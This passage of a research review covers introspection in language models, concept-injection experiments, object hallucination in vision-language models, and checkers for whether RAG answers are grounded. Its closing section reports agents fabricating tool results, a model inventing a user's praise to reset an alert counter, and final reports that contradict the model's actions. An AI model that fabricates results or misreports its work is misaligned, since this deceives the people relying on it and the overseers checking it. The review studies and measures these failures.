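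In smaller models, a general bias toward answering "yes" may fully explain the apparent detection of injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injected vectors into Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. It asked the model about injected thoughts, but also asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Stronger injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, with no sign of a specific effect on the question about injected thoughts.

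### A default "no" and a threshold

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit behind detection in Gemma 3-27B, a model with 62 layers. Lindsey was one of the researchers. They used transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs with many separate features, and traced three steps:

1. The vector, added at layer 37, activates features that the researchers call evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of these, and each responds to change in its own preferred direction.
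2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61, which favour the answer "no".
3. If they suppress the gates enough, the model answers "yes".

The gates are fully active when there is no injection. When the researchers injected vectors but reset the main gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection led the model to report one in up to 25.1% of cases. The gates therefore help cause the report, which is good evidence that the model uses the signal.

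Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the network. When the researchers prefilled an answer that claimed a detection, the model named the right concept in 57.7% of cases. It still did so in 46.2% of cases when they also set the gates back to normal.

The gates make the model's threshold for reporting very strict. Removing a direction in the activations that controls refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. As in the word-pair experiments, sensitivity can be separated from bias:

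d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) ≈ 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8

If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier examples, then with the same d′, a threshold strict enough to give 10.8% detection would give about 0.1% false alarms, which would look like zero in most experiments. A lower threshold could therefore explain the whole change, even if the model got no better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. A production model that almost always answers "no" may have much the same evidence as one that answers "yes" more often.

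Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to improve the reports and added it on every trial. On concepts left out of its training, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. Because the vector was the same on every trial, it couldn't indicate which trials had an injection, so that information must have come from the model's own processing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a similar effect from a prompt. According to Macar and colleagues, explaining to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model how introspection might work in a transformer raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

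Models seem to learn to tell the trials apart during post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that didn't. In OLMo-3.1-32B, training on example answers didn't help, and the model first succeeded after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered. This explains why base models did so badly in the original experiment, but not why comparing answers would teach a model to notice changes in its activations.

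Macar and colleagues tested whether the circuit only detects vectors that happen to push towards "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led to a report. A detector of departures from the normal state can explain these cases, but a push towards "yes" along a single direction can't, because reversing the vector should then push towards "no".

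The circuit is therefore stronger evidence for the anomaly account than against Singh and colleagues' objection. It shows that detection involves real processing in the model, not just a tendency to agree. But the experiments compared injections with ordinary trials, not with manipulated prompts, so they don't show whether a text about an obsession with apples would suppress the same gates.

### Finding the altered token

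Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided yes-or-no questions. They showed a model ten labelled words and added a vector at one of them, or at none, without changing the text. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none", and only its first token counted. A general push towards "yes" can't produce the right label. The averages over six ways of labelling the words were:

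| Model | Named the altered word | Answered "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Choosing one of the ten words at random would be right 10% of the time, and random vectors of the same size gave lower accuracy than that. In the control most relevant to source monitoring, the researchers wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting it, and accuracy was also low. The models' answers therefore distinguished an injected concept from a written one to some extent, since the models weren't just picking the place where the concept appeared.

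This answers part of the challenge from the three-way test, but the written word was a mild manipulation. An anomaly detector would respond to an instruction to be obsessed with apples but not to one more unrelated word in a list, which isn't unusual. The models also never had to say whether a concept came from the text or from an injection.

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that affect the models' answers. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which word it names. When the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. Macar and colleagues had found that attention contributed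 little to detection, but the tasks differ. Naming a word requires moving information from its position to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do.

These rates come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that model located best in preliminary tests. By contrast, in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered parts of eight open models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The AUROC of their reports was 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

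The activations contained information about the interventions. Linear probes detected them with accuracies of 95.8% and 75% in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated their strength. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial, but its stated confidence separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. That could be a trace of monitoring, or a disturbed model may just express less confidence about everything.

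As a check, Ferrara used a model fine-tuned to report such interventions. It correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, even though the injected directions were absent from its training. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave these smaller models without a reliable way to use the signal in their answers, and a modest amount of extra training can provide one. But this model, too, only had to tell altered runs from unaltered ones, so it might still mistake a strange prompt for an injection.

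## Telling image content from expectation in vision-language models

A vision-language model has to distinguish what is in an image from what it expects to be there. This is difficult partly because the image reaches the language model as vectors, in the same stream as the words. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a separate network called a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and a learned projection converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Gemma-3-27B, for example, receives 256 of these converted vectors, called image tokens, per image.

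When the model writes a caption, each word depends on both the image and the text so far. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, separate the two with Bayes' rule:

log P(object | image, text) = log P(object | text) + log [P(image | object, text) / P(image | text)]

Suppose a model has written "a table with plates, knives and", and the text alone gives "forks" a probability of 0.6. If the image contains no evidence either way, the ratio in the last term is 1 and the probability stays at 0.6, so the model will probably mention forks anyway. The image can also indirectly support an object it doesn't show, as when a picture of a bathroom makes "toothbrush" more likely.

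In one example from *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the open model LLaVA-1.5 reported seven dwarfs in a picture that showed Snow White with six, and gave the same answer without the picture. The researchers also asked LLaVA whether photographs contained certain objects, and compared its output probabilities with those of its language model given only the text. The two were closer when LLaVA answered wrongly (a divergence of 0.46, where 0 means identical) than when it answered correctly (1.20).

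Ren and colleagues conclude that the language model is mainly responsible for invented objects, because the vision encoder on its own correctly answered 83% of the questions that LLaVA got wrong. But their other figures (precision of 84% and recall of 98%) imply that the object was in the image for about 82% of these questions. Always answering "present" would have scored almost as well as the encoder, which correctly rejected only about 15% of the absent objects. The test therefore doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause.

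### Image or caption?

Models do better when both sources are part of the input. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 open models an image with a caption that described something else, and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. They measured selectivity, the share of answers that came from the requested source minus the share from the other. A model that answers from the right source 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time scores 0.8. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, while many smaller models scored much lower.

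The best models have two cues for telling an image from its caption. Markers show where each begins, and image tokens themselves differ from word tokens. A linear probe separated the two kinds of token perfectly before the first layer of the language model. When the researchers swapped the markers, selectivity in three of the best models fell but stayed above zero, so these models relied more on the tokens' own properties than on the markers. Answers about the image remained accurate, but accuracy on the caption fell to around chance, probably because only the label distinguishes a caption from other text.

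The models use these signals. Hua and colleagues trained vectors to reverse the attribution and added them at the markers in early and middle layers. On 100 new examples, Qwen2.5-VL-32B then nearly always described the caption when asked about the image, and vice versa. They also removed the markers but kept the caption and image tokens' activations from when the markers were present. This brought selectivity for captions back to about 0.6 in two of the three models, so the tokens themselves contain some information about the label.

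An expectation has no tokens of its own, so a model can't recognise it in this way.

### Injected or seen?

*Did I See It or Think It?* tests this harder case with concept injection. The researchers showed the model either a plain grey image or a picture of an object and, independently of the image, injected an unrelated concept on some trials. The prompt explained that an experimenter might inject "thoughts" and that these were separate from the image. The model then had to name the main object it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and, if so, name the thought. For example, it might correctly report seeing a laptop and having an injected thought about an airplane.

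The researchers scaled each injection to the size of the activation it changed:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector h, v is the unit vector in the concept's direction, and α is the injection strength. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and injecting v = (1, 0) at α = 0.2 gives (4, 4). Without this scaling, layers would be hard to compare, because the raw concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41.

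They injected a thought by changing only the tokens that open the model's answer and the tokens it generated next. For a sight, they changed only the image tokens, using a vector made from activations on pictures of the concept.

Because an injected vector can itself make a model write the word, the researchers repeated the thought injections, as a baseline, with a prompt that asked for the first word that came to mind and didn't mention injected thoughts. The table shows results with the grey image, counting only exact names:

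| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept as an injected thought | Named it as the first word that came to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | Didn't follow the format |

Only Gemma-3-27B beat its baseline, scoring 35% against 15% on a measure that also accepts some related words. The paper's summary instead compares the 35% with 3%, which is the baseline on a stricter measure. The difference is clear on both measures, and the other controls support it. Gemma reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one, and never for random vectors of the same strength. Injections also did not make it answer "yes" to any of 100 unrelated questions whose correct answer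 was "no".

Gemma was much less reliable at identifying the source. With the grey image, it never listed the injected concept as something it saw at α = 0.1, but it did so in 23% of trials at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. When the image showed an object, Gemma usually named the object correctly, but fully correct reports of the injected thought fell from 35% with the grey image to 3%. There was no such drop when the concept was injected four layers earlier, but the rate with the grey image was then only 8%. In LLaVA, a visible object raised correct reports from 7% to 16%.

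The wording of the prompt also mattered. Without the sentence distinguishing thoughts from the image, Gemma's correct reports fell to 10%, and it listed the injected concept as something it saw in 65% of trials. With another version of the prompt and nothing injected, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary pictures, naming associations such as "loyalty" for a dog.

When the researchers injected the visual pattern for a concept into the image tokens at layer 21, Gemma reported seeing the concept in almost half of the trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. When they injected strong random vectors into the same tokens, it reported an injection in up to 46% of trials. Gemma can therefore detect a disturbance in these tokens, but it reports a coherent pattern as an object. It's hard to call this an error, because the language model receives the picture only through these tokens,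 and after the injection they resemble the tokens for a picture of the object.

### Two reasons for a missing report

To find out at which layers a visible object interferes, the researchers replaced the activations at all 256 image tokens with those from the grey image, starting at a chosen layer. Starting at layer 5 or 15 restored correct reports to about 33%. Starting at layer 25 or later left them below 3%, and Gemma then listed the injected concept as seen in 69% to 77% of trials. Information from the image had apparently reached the text tokens between layers 15 and 25. The researchers suggest that this information puts the model in a state that represents something being visible, and that the injection then determines what that thing is, but they didn't measure such a state directly.

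In other cases the concept was available but Gemma didn't report it. When asked about injection before being asked what it saw, Gemma reported no injections. The researchers then added a direction, computed from half of the concepts, that separates activations leading to "yes" from those leading to "no". On the other half, Gemma reported an injection in 80% of trials and was fully correct in 39%. The direction was the same for every concept, so it couldn't have supplied the concepts' names.

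With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's text experiments, the same direction also produced more "yes" answers, but only 3% of reports were fully correct. In 49% of trials, Gemma still listed the concept as something it had seen. It seems to have attributed the concept to the image, and pushing it towards "yes" didn't change that. With the standard prompt, the direction raised the false alarm rate to 83%, so it isn't a general remedy. The two patterns don't prove that Gemma has separate circuits for them.

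### Injected objects in captions

The same injections affect ordinary captions. The researchers asked for captions of 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts, and injected objects that weren't in the photographs. A sight injection put the object into 87% of captions. A thought injection did so in 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. No caption mentioned the object when the researchers injected nothing or a random vector.

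By contrast, when asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma answered "yes" in 12% to 19% of cases with an injection and 7% without. Injecting an unrelated object or a random vector had a similar effect, so even this small rise wasn't specific to the object.

Gemma also denied intending wrong words more firmly than the Claude models did in Lindsey's experiments. When the researchers prefilled its answer with an object that wasn't in the picture, it said in 99% of cases that it hadn't intended the word. Injecting the concept beforehand made it accept the word as intended in at most 1.3% of cases. Gemma may simply have checked the word against the picture.

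### Does Gemma have a reality threshold?

Gemma more often lists an injected concept as seen when the injection is strong, much as people in Dijkstra and Fleming's experiments were more likely to judge imagery real when it was vivid. A threshold on signal strength could explain both results, but Gemma's has a simpler possible explanation. The injected vector makes the concept's name more likely at every word of the answer, and the standard prompt first asks what the model sees. A strong vector could make Gemma write the name in that first part without judging where the concept came from.

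The injection experiments can't show whether injected and visible signals add up in Gemma, as imagery and perception seem to in people. When the injected concept matched the picture, Gemma reported seeing it in 87% to 99% of trials, but it named 147 of the 150 pictures correctly without any injection. Testing this would require pictures that are hard to make out.

In Gemma, the source of a concept vector matters as well as its strength. When the researchers added vectors made from text at the image tokens, Gemma never reported seeing the concept, at any strength. In early layers, text and pictures of the same thing have quite different directions. At layer 13, only 4% of concepts had a picture direction whose closest text direction was for the same concept, compared with 67% at layer 53. People, by contrast, seem to use much of the same neural code for seeing and imagining.

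### Signs of an invented object

Nobody injects concepts in ordinary use, so researchers look for signals that separate real objects from invented ones in a model's own captions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that many existing measures, such as the model's confidence in a word, show how strongly the model supports an object but not whether that support comes from the image. One part of their method compares the two sources:

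reliance on the image = S_image / (S_image + S_text)

S_image measures how well the object's name matches the image tokens, giving more weight to tokens that favour that object. S_text measures how similar the name is to the closest earlier words in the caption. With S_image = 0.6 and S_text = 0.2, the reliance is 0.75.

This score was low for toothbrushes that a model had invented in a picture of a bathroom. A second score, which measures evidence of the object itself, was low for a ski that a model had reported in a skateboarding picture, where poles and body posture suggested skiing. Together, the two scores had an average AUROC of 0.85 on four models and 0.82 on four others.

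These figures need to be compared with a baseline that uses only word position, because models invent more objects towards the end of a caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven detectors on six models. Word position, which contains no information about the image, had an average AUROC of 0.80, while the best detector reached 0.81.

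One detector uses the model's attention to the image, and another uses its attention to the earlier words of the caption. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, both worked almost as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one but kept the caption. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, it invented objects earlier in the caption, and both detectors fell to near chance. Some of the other detectors did depend on the image, since replacing it with a blank one reduced them to chance or below.

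Chen and colleagues didn't include VisER in their main comparison. Its text score may have a similar weakness, because it averages the closest matches among the earlier words, and a longer caption has more words to match. *HALP* (2026) avoids the problem of position by estimating hallucination risk from activations before the model writes anything.

Asking a model whether an object is in the image works surprisingly well for detecting objects it invented in a caption. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked models about each object in their captions without showing them the captions. The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented. Their probability of answering "yes" separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. This fits the injection results, where objects appeared in captions much more readily than in answers to direct questions. But the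 model is processing the image again, which doesn't require a record of why it wrote the word.

For the remaining invented objects, the model repeated its mistake. Wang and Lai trained a linear classifier on the activations at the object's name to catch some of these. Instead of human labels, they used four internal signals, including how much the activations change when a plain grey image replaces the real one:

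image dependence = 1 − cos(h with the image, h with the grey image)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a value near 0 means the image made little difference. The 35% of mentions that the classifier rated riskiest included 68% to 82% of the invented objects that the model still affirmed, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects it affirmed. The classifier worked best on activations from around the middle layers.

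Adding the classifier to the direct question raised the AUROC only slightly, to between 0.92 and 0.96. Wang and Lai used the combination to block about the riskiest 20% of mentions while LLaVA-1.5-7B was writing. Across 500 photographs, the number of invented objects fell from 431 to 183, and the number of real ones fell from 1,232 to 1,198.

### Answers about missing images

A model can also describe an image it was never given. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from visual questions and found that models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average.

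Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of the same behaviour when an image is present. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. For comparison, they used cases where the model said it couldn't answer once the image was removed. They then paired rewordings of the same question that had led to different labels. Linear probes on the residual stream identified the label with 72% accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B, a small model, and 61% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 92% and 77% when a probe received the difference between the two members of a pair, but an operator checking a single answer wouldn't have a pair to compare.

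The labels are also uncertain, because a model may read an answer from the image even if it could have guessed the answer without it, just as it may read a familiar fact from a document. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages are guesses from the question while others involve false visual content in the activations, but they leave the causal test to future work.

Training can make vision-language models less likely to answer questions when the image is blank or wrong. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), it lowered the rate of such answers from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models stopped answering when the image was blank. Their remaining errors mostly involved real images of the right kind that weren't the ones the questions were about. The training also made the models sometimes decline to answer when the image was valid.

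### Changing the answer from inside

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested what causes hallucinations in five models. They asked the models about absent objects that often occur in similar scenes, added noise to the image tokens, and restored the original output of one attention or MLP component at a time. Some components had more effect when the model answered correctly, and others when it hallucinated. Weakening the second group reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Weakening random components tended to increase hallucinations slightly.

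A hallucination in this test is a wrong "yes", but the test also asks about objects that are in the image. If wrong "yes" answers become rarer but accuracy doesn't improve, wrong "no" answers must have become more common. The intervention may have made the models more inclined to say "no" without making them better at telling which objects are present.

Liu and colleagues also found that the first group of components pushes towards the truth when the model is right and towards the invented object when it is wrong. Much of this follows from the method, because they selected these components for having more effect on correct answers, and restoring activations from a run that ended in a hallucination will tend to bring the hallucination back.

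Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, provide clearer evidence that models use different parts to answer from the image and from memory. They showed five models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. The models often answered "blue" even when asked about the usual colour, which they got right in only 18% to 56% of cases. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) likewise found that a conflicting image tends to override what a model has learned.

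Lietzow and colleagues looked at examples where a model got both questions right and identified a small group of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, that supported answers from memory. Switching these heads off changed 68% to 96% of the answers from memory but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those from the image. The researchers also selected heads by changing the image instead of the question. Switching those off changed 2% to 41% of the answers from the image, so some heads matter for answers from the image too.

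Images easily override memory when they give strong evidence, as a picture of a blue strawberry does of its colour. Models may still invent an object, such as a missing fork, because its absence leaves them with little evidence either way. Switching off the memory heads while a model writes captions would show whether they also contribute to the objects it invents.

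## Checking whether an answer is grounded in its sources

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the prompt. The answer can still include statements that those documents don't support. A grounding checker compares the finished answer with the documents to find such statements, which may contradict the documents or add information that isn't in them. It doesn't check whether statements are true, so one that accurately repeats a document's mistake passes.

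Whether a document supports an answer is a separate question from whether the model took the answer from it. Suppose a leaflet says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and that a museum began its guided walks there in 1998. If a model gives 1932 as the opening year, the leaflet supports its answer, even if the model recalled the year from training. If it gives 1998, it has copied a year from the leaflet, but the leaflet doesn't support that answer. A detector that perfectly identified where answers came from, which the AttriWiki probe approximates, would accept 1998 and could flag 1932 if the model had recalled it from training.

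### Attention and copying

Lookback Lens, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, measures how much of a model's attention goes to the document. For each attention head, at each token of the answer, it computes

lookback ratio = A_document / (A_document + A_answer)

where A_document is the average attention to the document's tokens and A_answer the average attention to the earlier tokens of the answer. With averages of 0.003 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.75. A linear classifier then combines the ratios of all the heads.

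ReDeEP, from the same year, compares how much an answer draws on the retrieved text with how much it draws on knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Methods of this kind measure how much the model's copying components and its MLPs contribute to an answer, so they need access to the internals of the model that wrote it. Companies that sell models through an interface usually don't give outsiders that access.

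Both methods can fail on the bridge example. If the model copies the wrong date, "1998", it attends to the leaflet and uses its copying heads, so the answer looks grounded. A correct "1932" from memory looks suspicious. Attention can also vary with position in the answer, as it did in the image captions where attention-based detectors still worked with a blank picture.

### A probe on a model that only reads

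In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) checked grounding without using the model that wrote the text. They gave a separate "observer" model a source text followed by one more sentence. They then trained a linear probe to predict, from the observer's activations at the final full stop, whether the source supported the sentence.

A language model wrote summary sentences for two collections of news articles, some faithful and some with a made-up detail. A third dataset, ContraTales, contains 2,000 short stories, some with endings that contradict the earlier text, such as a bald character going for a haircut.

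The probe reached an F1 score of 0.98 on one of the news collections with Gemma-2-9B as the observer. It reached 0.70 on ContraTales in the best layers, and a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version reached 0.84. In a separate comparison on the stories, the probe scored 0.75, while a measure of word overlap scored 0.66 and Lookback Lens scored 0.48.

The F1 scores on the stories look better than they are. If half the endings contradict their story, a checker that labels every ending a contradiction catches every real contradiction and raises an equal number of false alarms. Its F1 is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, which is only slightly below a score of 0.70.

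The news scores may be inflated too. The same model wrote the faithful and the unfaithful sentences, but from different instructions, and telling it to make something up may give its sentences a recognisable style. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Running the probe on the sentences without their articles would show how much of the score comes from style.

The probe detects that the sentence doesn't fit the text before it. It can't be reading an internal record of where the sentence came from, because the observer didn't write the sentence. In line with this, the probe's score rose from 0.75 to 0.89 when the researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter observer on 1,000 consistent stories and then refitted the probe. The training had probably made the observer better at following that kind of story.

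The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They added it to layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B once, as the model began to summarise a news article, and generated 128 summaries at each strength:

| Push | Hallucination rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards "unsupported" | 0.86 | Below 0.05 |
| Strongest towards "supported" | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The direction influences the output, but it may partly represent how much new material a text introduces. When the researchers ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages with the lowest scores were also repetitive. A summary that keeps repeating itself makes few unsupported claims, but that doesn't make it a better summary.

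### Reading the answer with and without the document

Another approach removes the document and looks at what changes. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a scoring model read a fixed answer twice and computes for each sentence

gap = average of [ln p(token | document) − ln p(token | no document)]

Suppose the tokens of a sentence have an average log-probability of −1.2 with the document and −2.0 without it. The gap is 0.8, which suggests the sentence depends on the document. If the two averages were −1.9 and −2.0, the gap would be only 0.1 and the checker would flag the sentence.

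The method needs no training, and the scoring model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages, six scoring models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters achieved AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75. Perplexity, computed only with the document present, achieved 0.60 to 0.67. Scoring each sentence separately worked better than giving every sentence the whole answer's score.

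Removing one part of the document at a time also suggests which passage a sentence is based on. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that the passage this method identified fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases.

Bouke notes that the gap measures how much a sentence depends on the document, not whether the document supports it. If the scoring model can already predict when the bridge opened, it gives "1932" a high probability with or without the leaflet, so the gap is small and the checker raises a false alarm. An unsupported sentence can pass the check because the document's topic makes the sentence's words more likely. The method did worst on RAGBench, a benchmark of short factual answers, with an AUROC of 0.60. Answers from memory are one likely reason, but other checkers also struggled on this benchmark, and the tests cut off the source text in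 about a quarter of cases.

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compare activations instead of probabilities, as Yu and colleagues did, but token by token. A separate open model reads the answer, and Δh_i is its final-layer vector at token i with the documents minus the one without them. This difference can be small even for a grounded token. Suppose an answer copies two prices from a document and then states their sum. The model can work out the sum from the answer's own earlier words, which are present in both readings. Furumai and colleagues therefore also compute

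c_i = Δh_i − Σ a_ij Δh_j

where the sum runs over the earlier tokens j of the answer and a_ij is the attention from token i to token j. The second term estimates how much of the documents' influence arrived through those earlier words. A small neural network trained on labelled tokens reads both Δh_i and c_i. A final step smooths the scores, because annotators mark whole phrases and a single flagged token in the middle of a sentence is usually noise. The method did better than five other detectors on both benchmarks in the study, with each of three open models as the reader.

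### Comparison with checkers that read only the text

A checker can also ignore activations and simply judge whether the documents support the answer. In *SIRIN*, a toolkit for detecting hallucinations, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of checker on the same data. They used the small model Qwen3-4B in three ways: with a probe on its activations, as a judge without further training, and as a judge after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The table gives AUROCs for whole answers:

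| Checker | RAGTruth, questions | RAGTruth, summaries | RAGTruth, descriptions of data | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B as an untrained judge | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B as a fine-tuned judge | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as an untrained judge | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The last column matters most for source monitoring, because Qwen3-4B wrote those answers itself. The fine-tuned judge, which sees only text, scored 0.09 higher than the probe there. The probe should have had an advantage if Qwen3-4B's activations held a useful record of what it had made up. Measures of the model's uncertainty while it wrote did worse than the probe, with a best AUROC of 0.69.

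On all four sets, the probe outperformed Qwen3-4B itself when the model was asked to judge grounding without fine-tuning. The model's activations therefore contain information about grounding that doesn't show up in its answers when it is asked directly. But the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, and the judge outperformed it after being fine-tuned on labels too.

Probes did relatively better at finding the exact words that lacked support. On PsiloQA, a dataset in which unsupported passages are marked, the best probe and the fine-tuned judge both had an AUROC of 0.76, although the judge's markings overlapped more with the dataset's.

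The main argument for signals from inside a model is that they might be cheaper. Bouke estimated the computation per sentence on RAGTruth, in billions of arithmetic operations:

| Checker | Computation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the document, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 429 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker, reading the whole document | 717 | 0.83 |
| With, without and with parts removed, 14-billion-parameter model and a classifier | 17,897 | 0.77 |
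| A 14-billion-parameter model as judge | 20,376 | 0.85 |

The method that needs the least computation uses about one forty-seventh as much as the judge. MiniCheck uses less than twice as much computation as that method and is far more accurate, so an operator would choose the first method mainly for a subject or language where no trained fact-checker works. Adding the sensitivity scores improved weaker text-only checkers but not the best ones, which were MiniCheck with the whole document and the judge.

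### New subjects and real use

A checker trained to recognize invented text in one field may fail in another. O'Neill and colleagues' probe lost little accuracy when they trained it on one news collection and tested it on the other, while the F1 score for word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. But both collections were news, and a language model wrote the made-up details in both.

*RAGognizer* (2026) tested a harder transfer, applying a detector for answers that should rest on a supplied document to questions without supporting context. The detector's AUROC there was 0.69, so the signal carried over only partly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) studied factual questions without documents in five models. It trained classifiers on each of six fields of knowledge and tested each one on all six. The neurons associated with hallucination differed between fields. Those questions test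 recall, and a checker that compares an answer with a document might transfer better because the comparison is much the same in any field.

In Bouke's tests, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 0.85 on RAGTruth and 0.88 on meeting summaries, but only 0.71 on RAGBench. The method that reads the answer with and without the document, using a model of the same size, scored 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60 on the same three datasets. A method that reads only the text can therefore still do worse on a difficult dataset.

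Parchiev and colleagues also tried their checkers in an assistant that answers questions from stored memories of past conversations. One check tested whether the retrieved memories were sufficient before the assistant answered, and another tested whether they supported the answer afterwards. When GPT-5.4-mini ran both checks, the assistant declined 35.9% of the questions and answered 79.3% of the rest correctly. Without checks, its accuracy on all questions was 62.4%.

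The share of questions answered wrongly fell from about 38% to 13%, but the share answered correctly also fell, from 62% to 51%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

When the assistant checked only after answering and declined 20% of the questions, probes on the model that wrote the answers gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 68.8% when GPT-5.4-mini was the judge. GPT-5.4-mini had no special training in this test, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier comparison.

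### Tool results that never existed

Agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a database, can make a different kind of grounding error. They may report a result from a call that never ran, so the source itself is missing. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a case in which the model invented a message from a user. Its task was to count consecutive alerts that no human responded to. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter. Anthropic lists this among erratic behaviours it saw in fewer than 0.001% of completions.

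Anthropic also used a classifier to measure how often a model's final report on a training episode contradicted what the model had done. In environments that all the compared models shared, this happened in 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found much higher rates in 13 older agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs in which an agent reported a tool's result without running any tool ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are also lower bounds.

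The software around the models caused much of the problem. An agent was supposed to write a tool call, wait for the result and then answer. But it could write the call and a final answer together, and the software then accepted the answer without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs of commercial models in which no tool ran. The answer contained a made-up result, such as a plausible temperature for Mumbai. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with the standard interface for tool calls.

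People who read only the final answer can miss such inventions. A simple scoring rule that looked for words from the task description accepted 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. A validator that checked the tool calls, their parameters and the values in the answer accepted 5.6%. Three human annotators, who also had only the task descriptions to check against, disagreed with the validator on 18 of 85 runs. In eight of those runs, the annotators accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool.

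### What logs can settle

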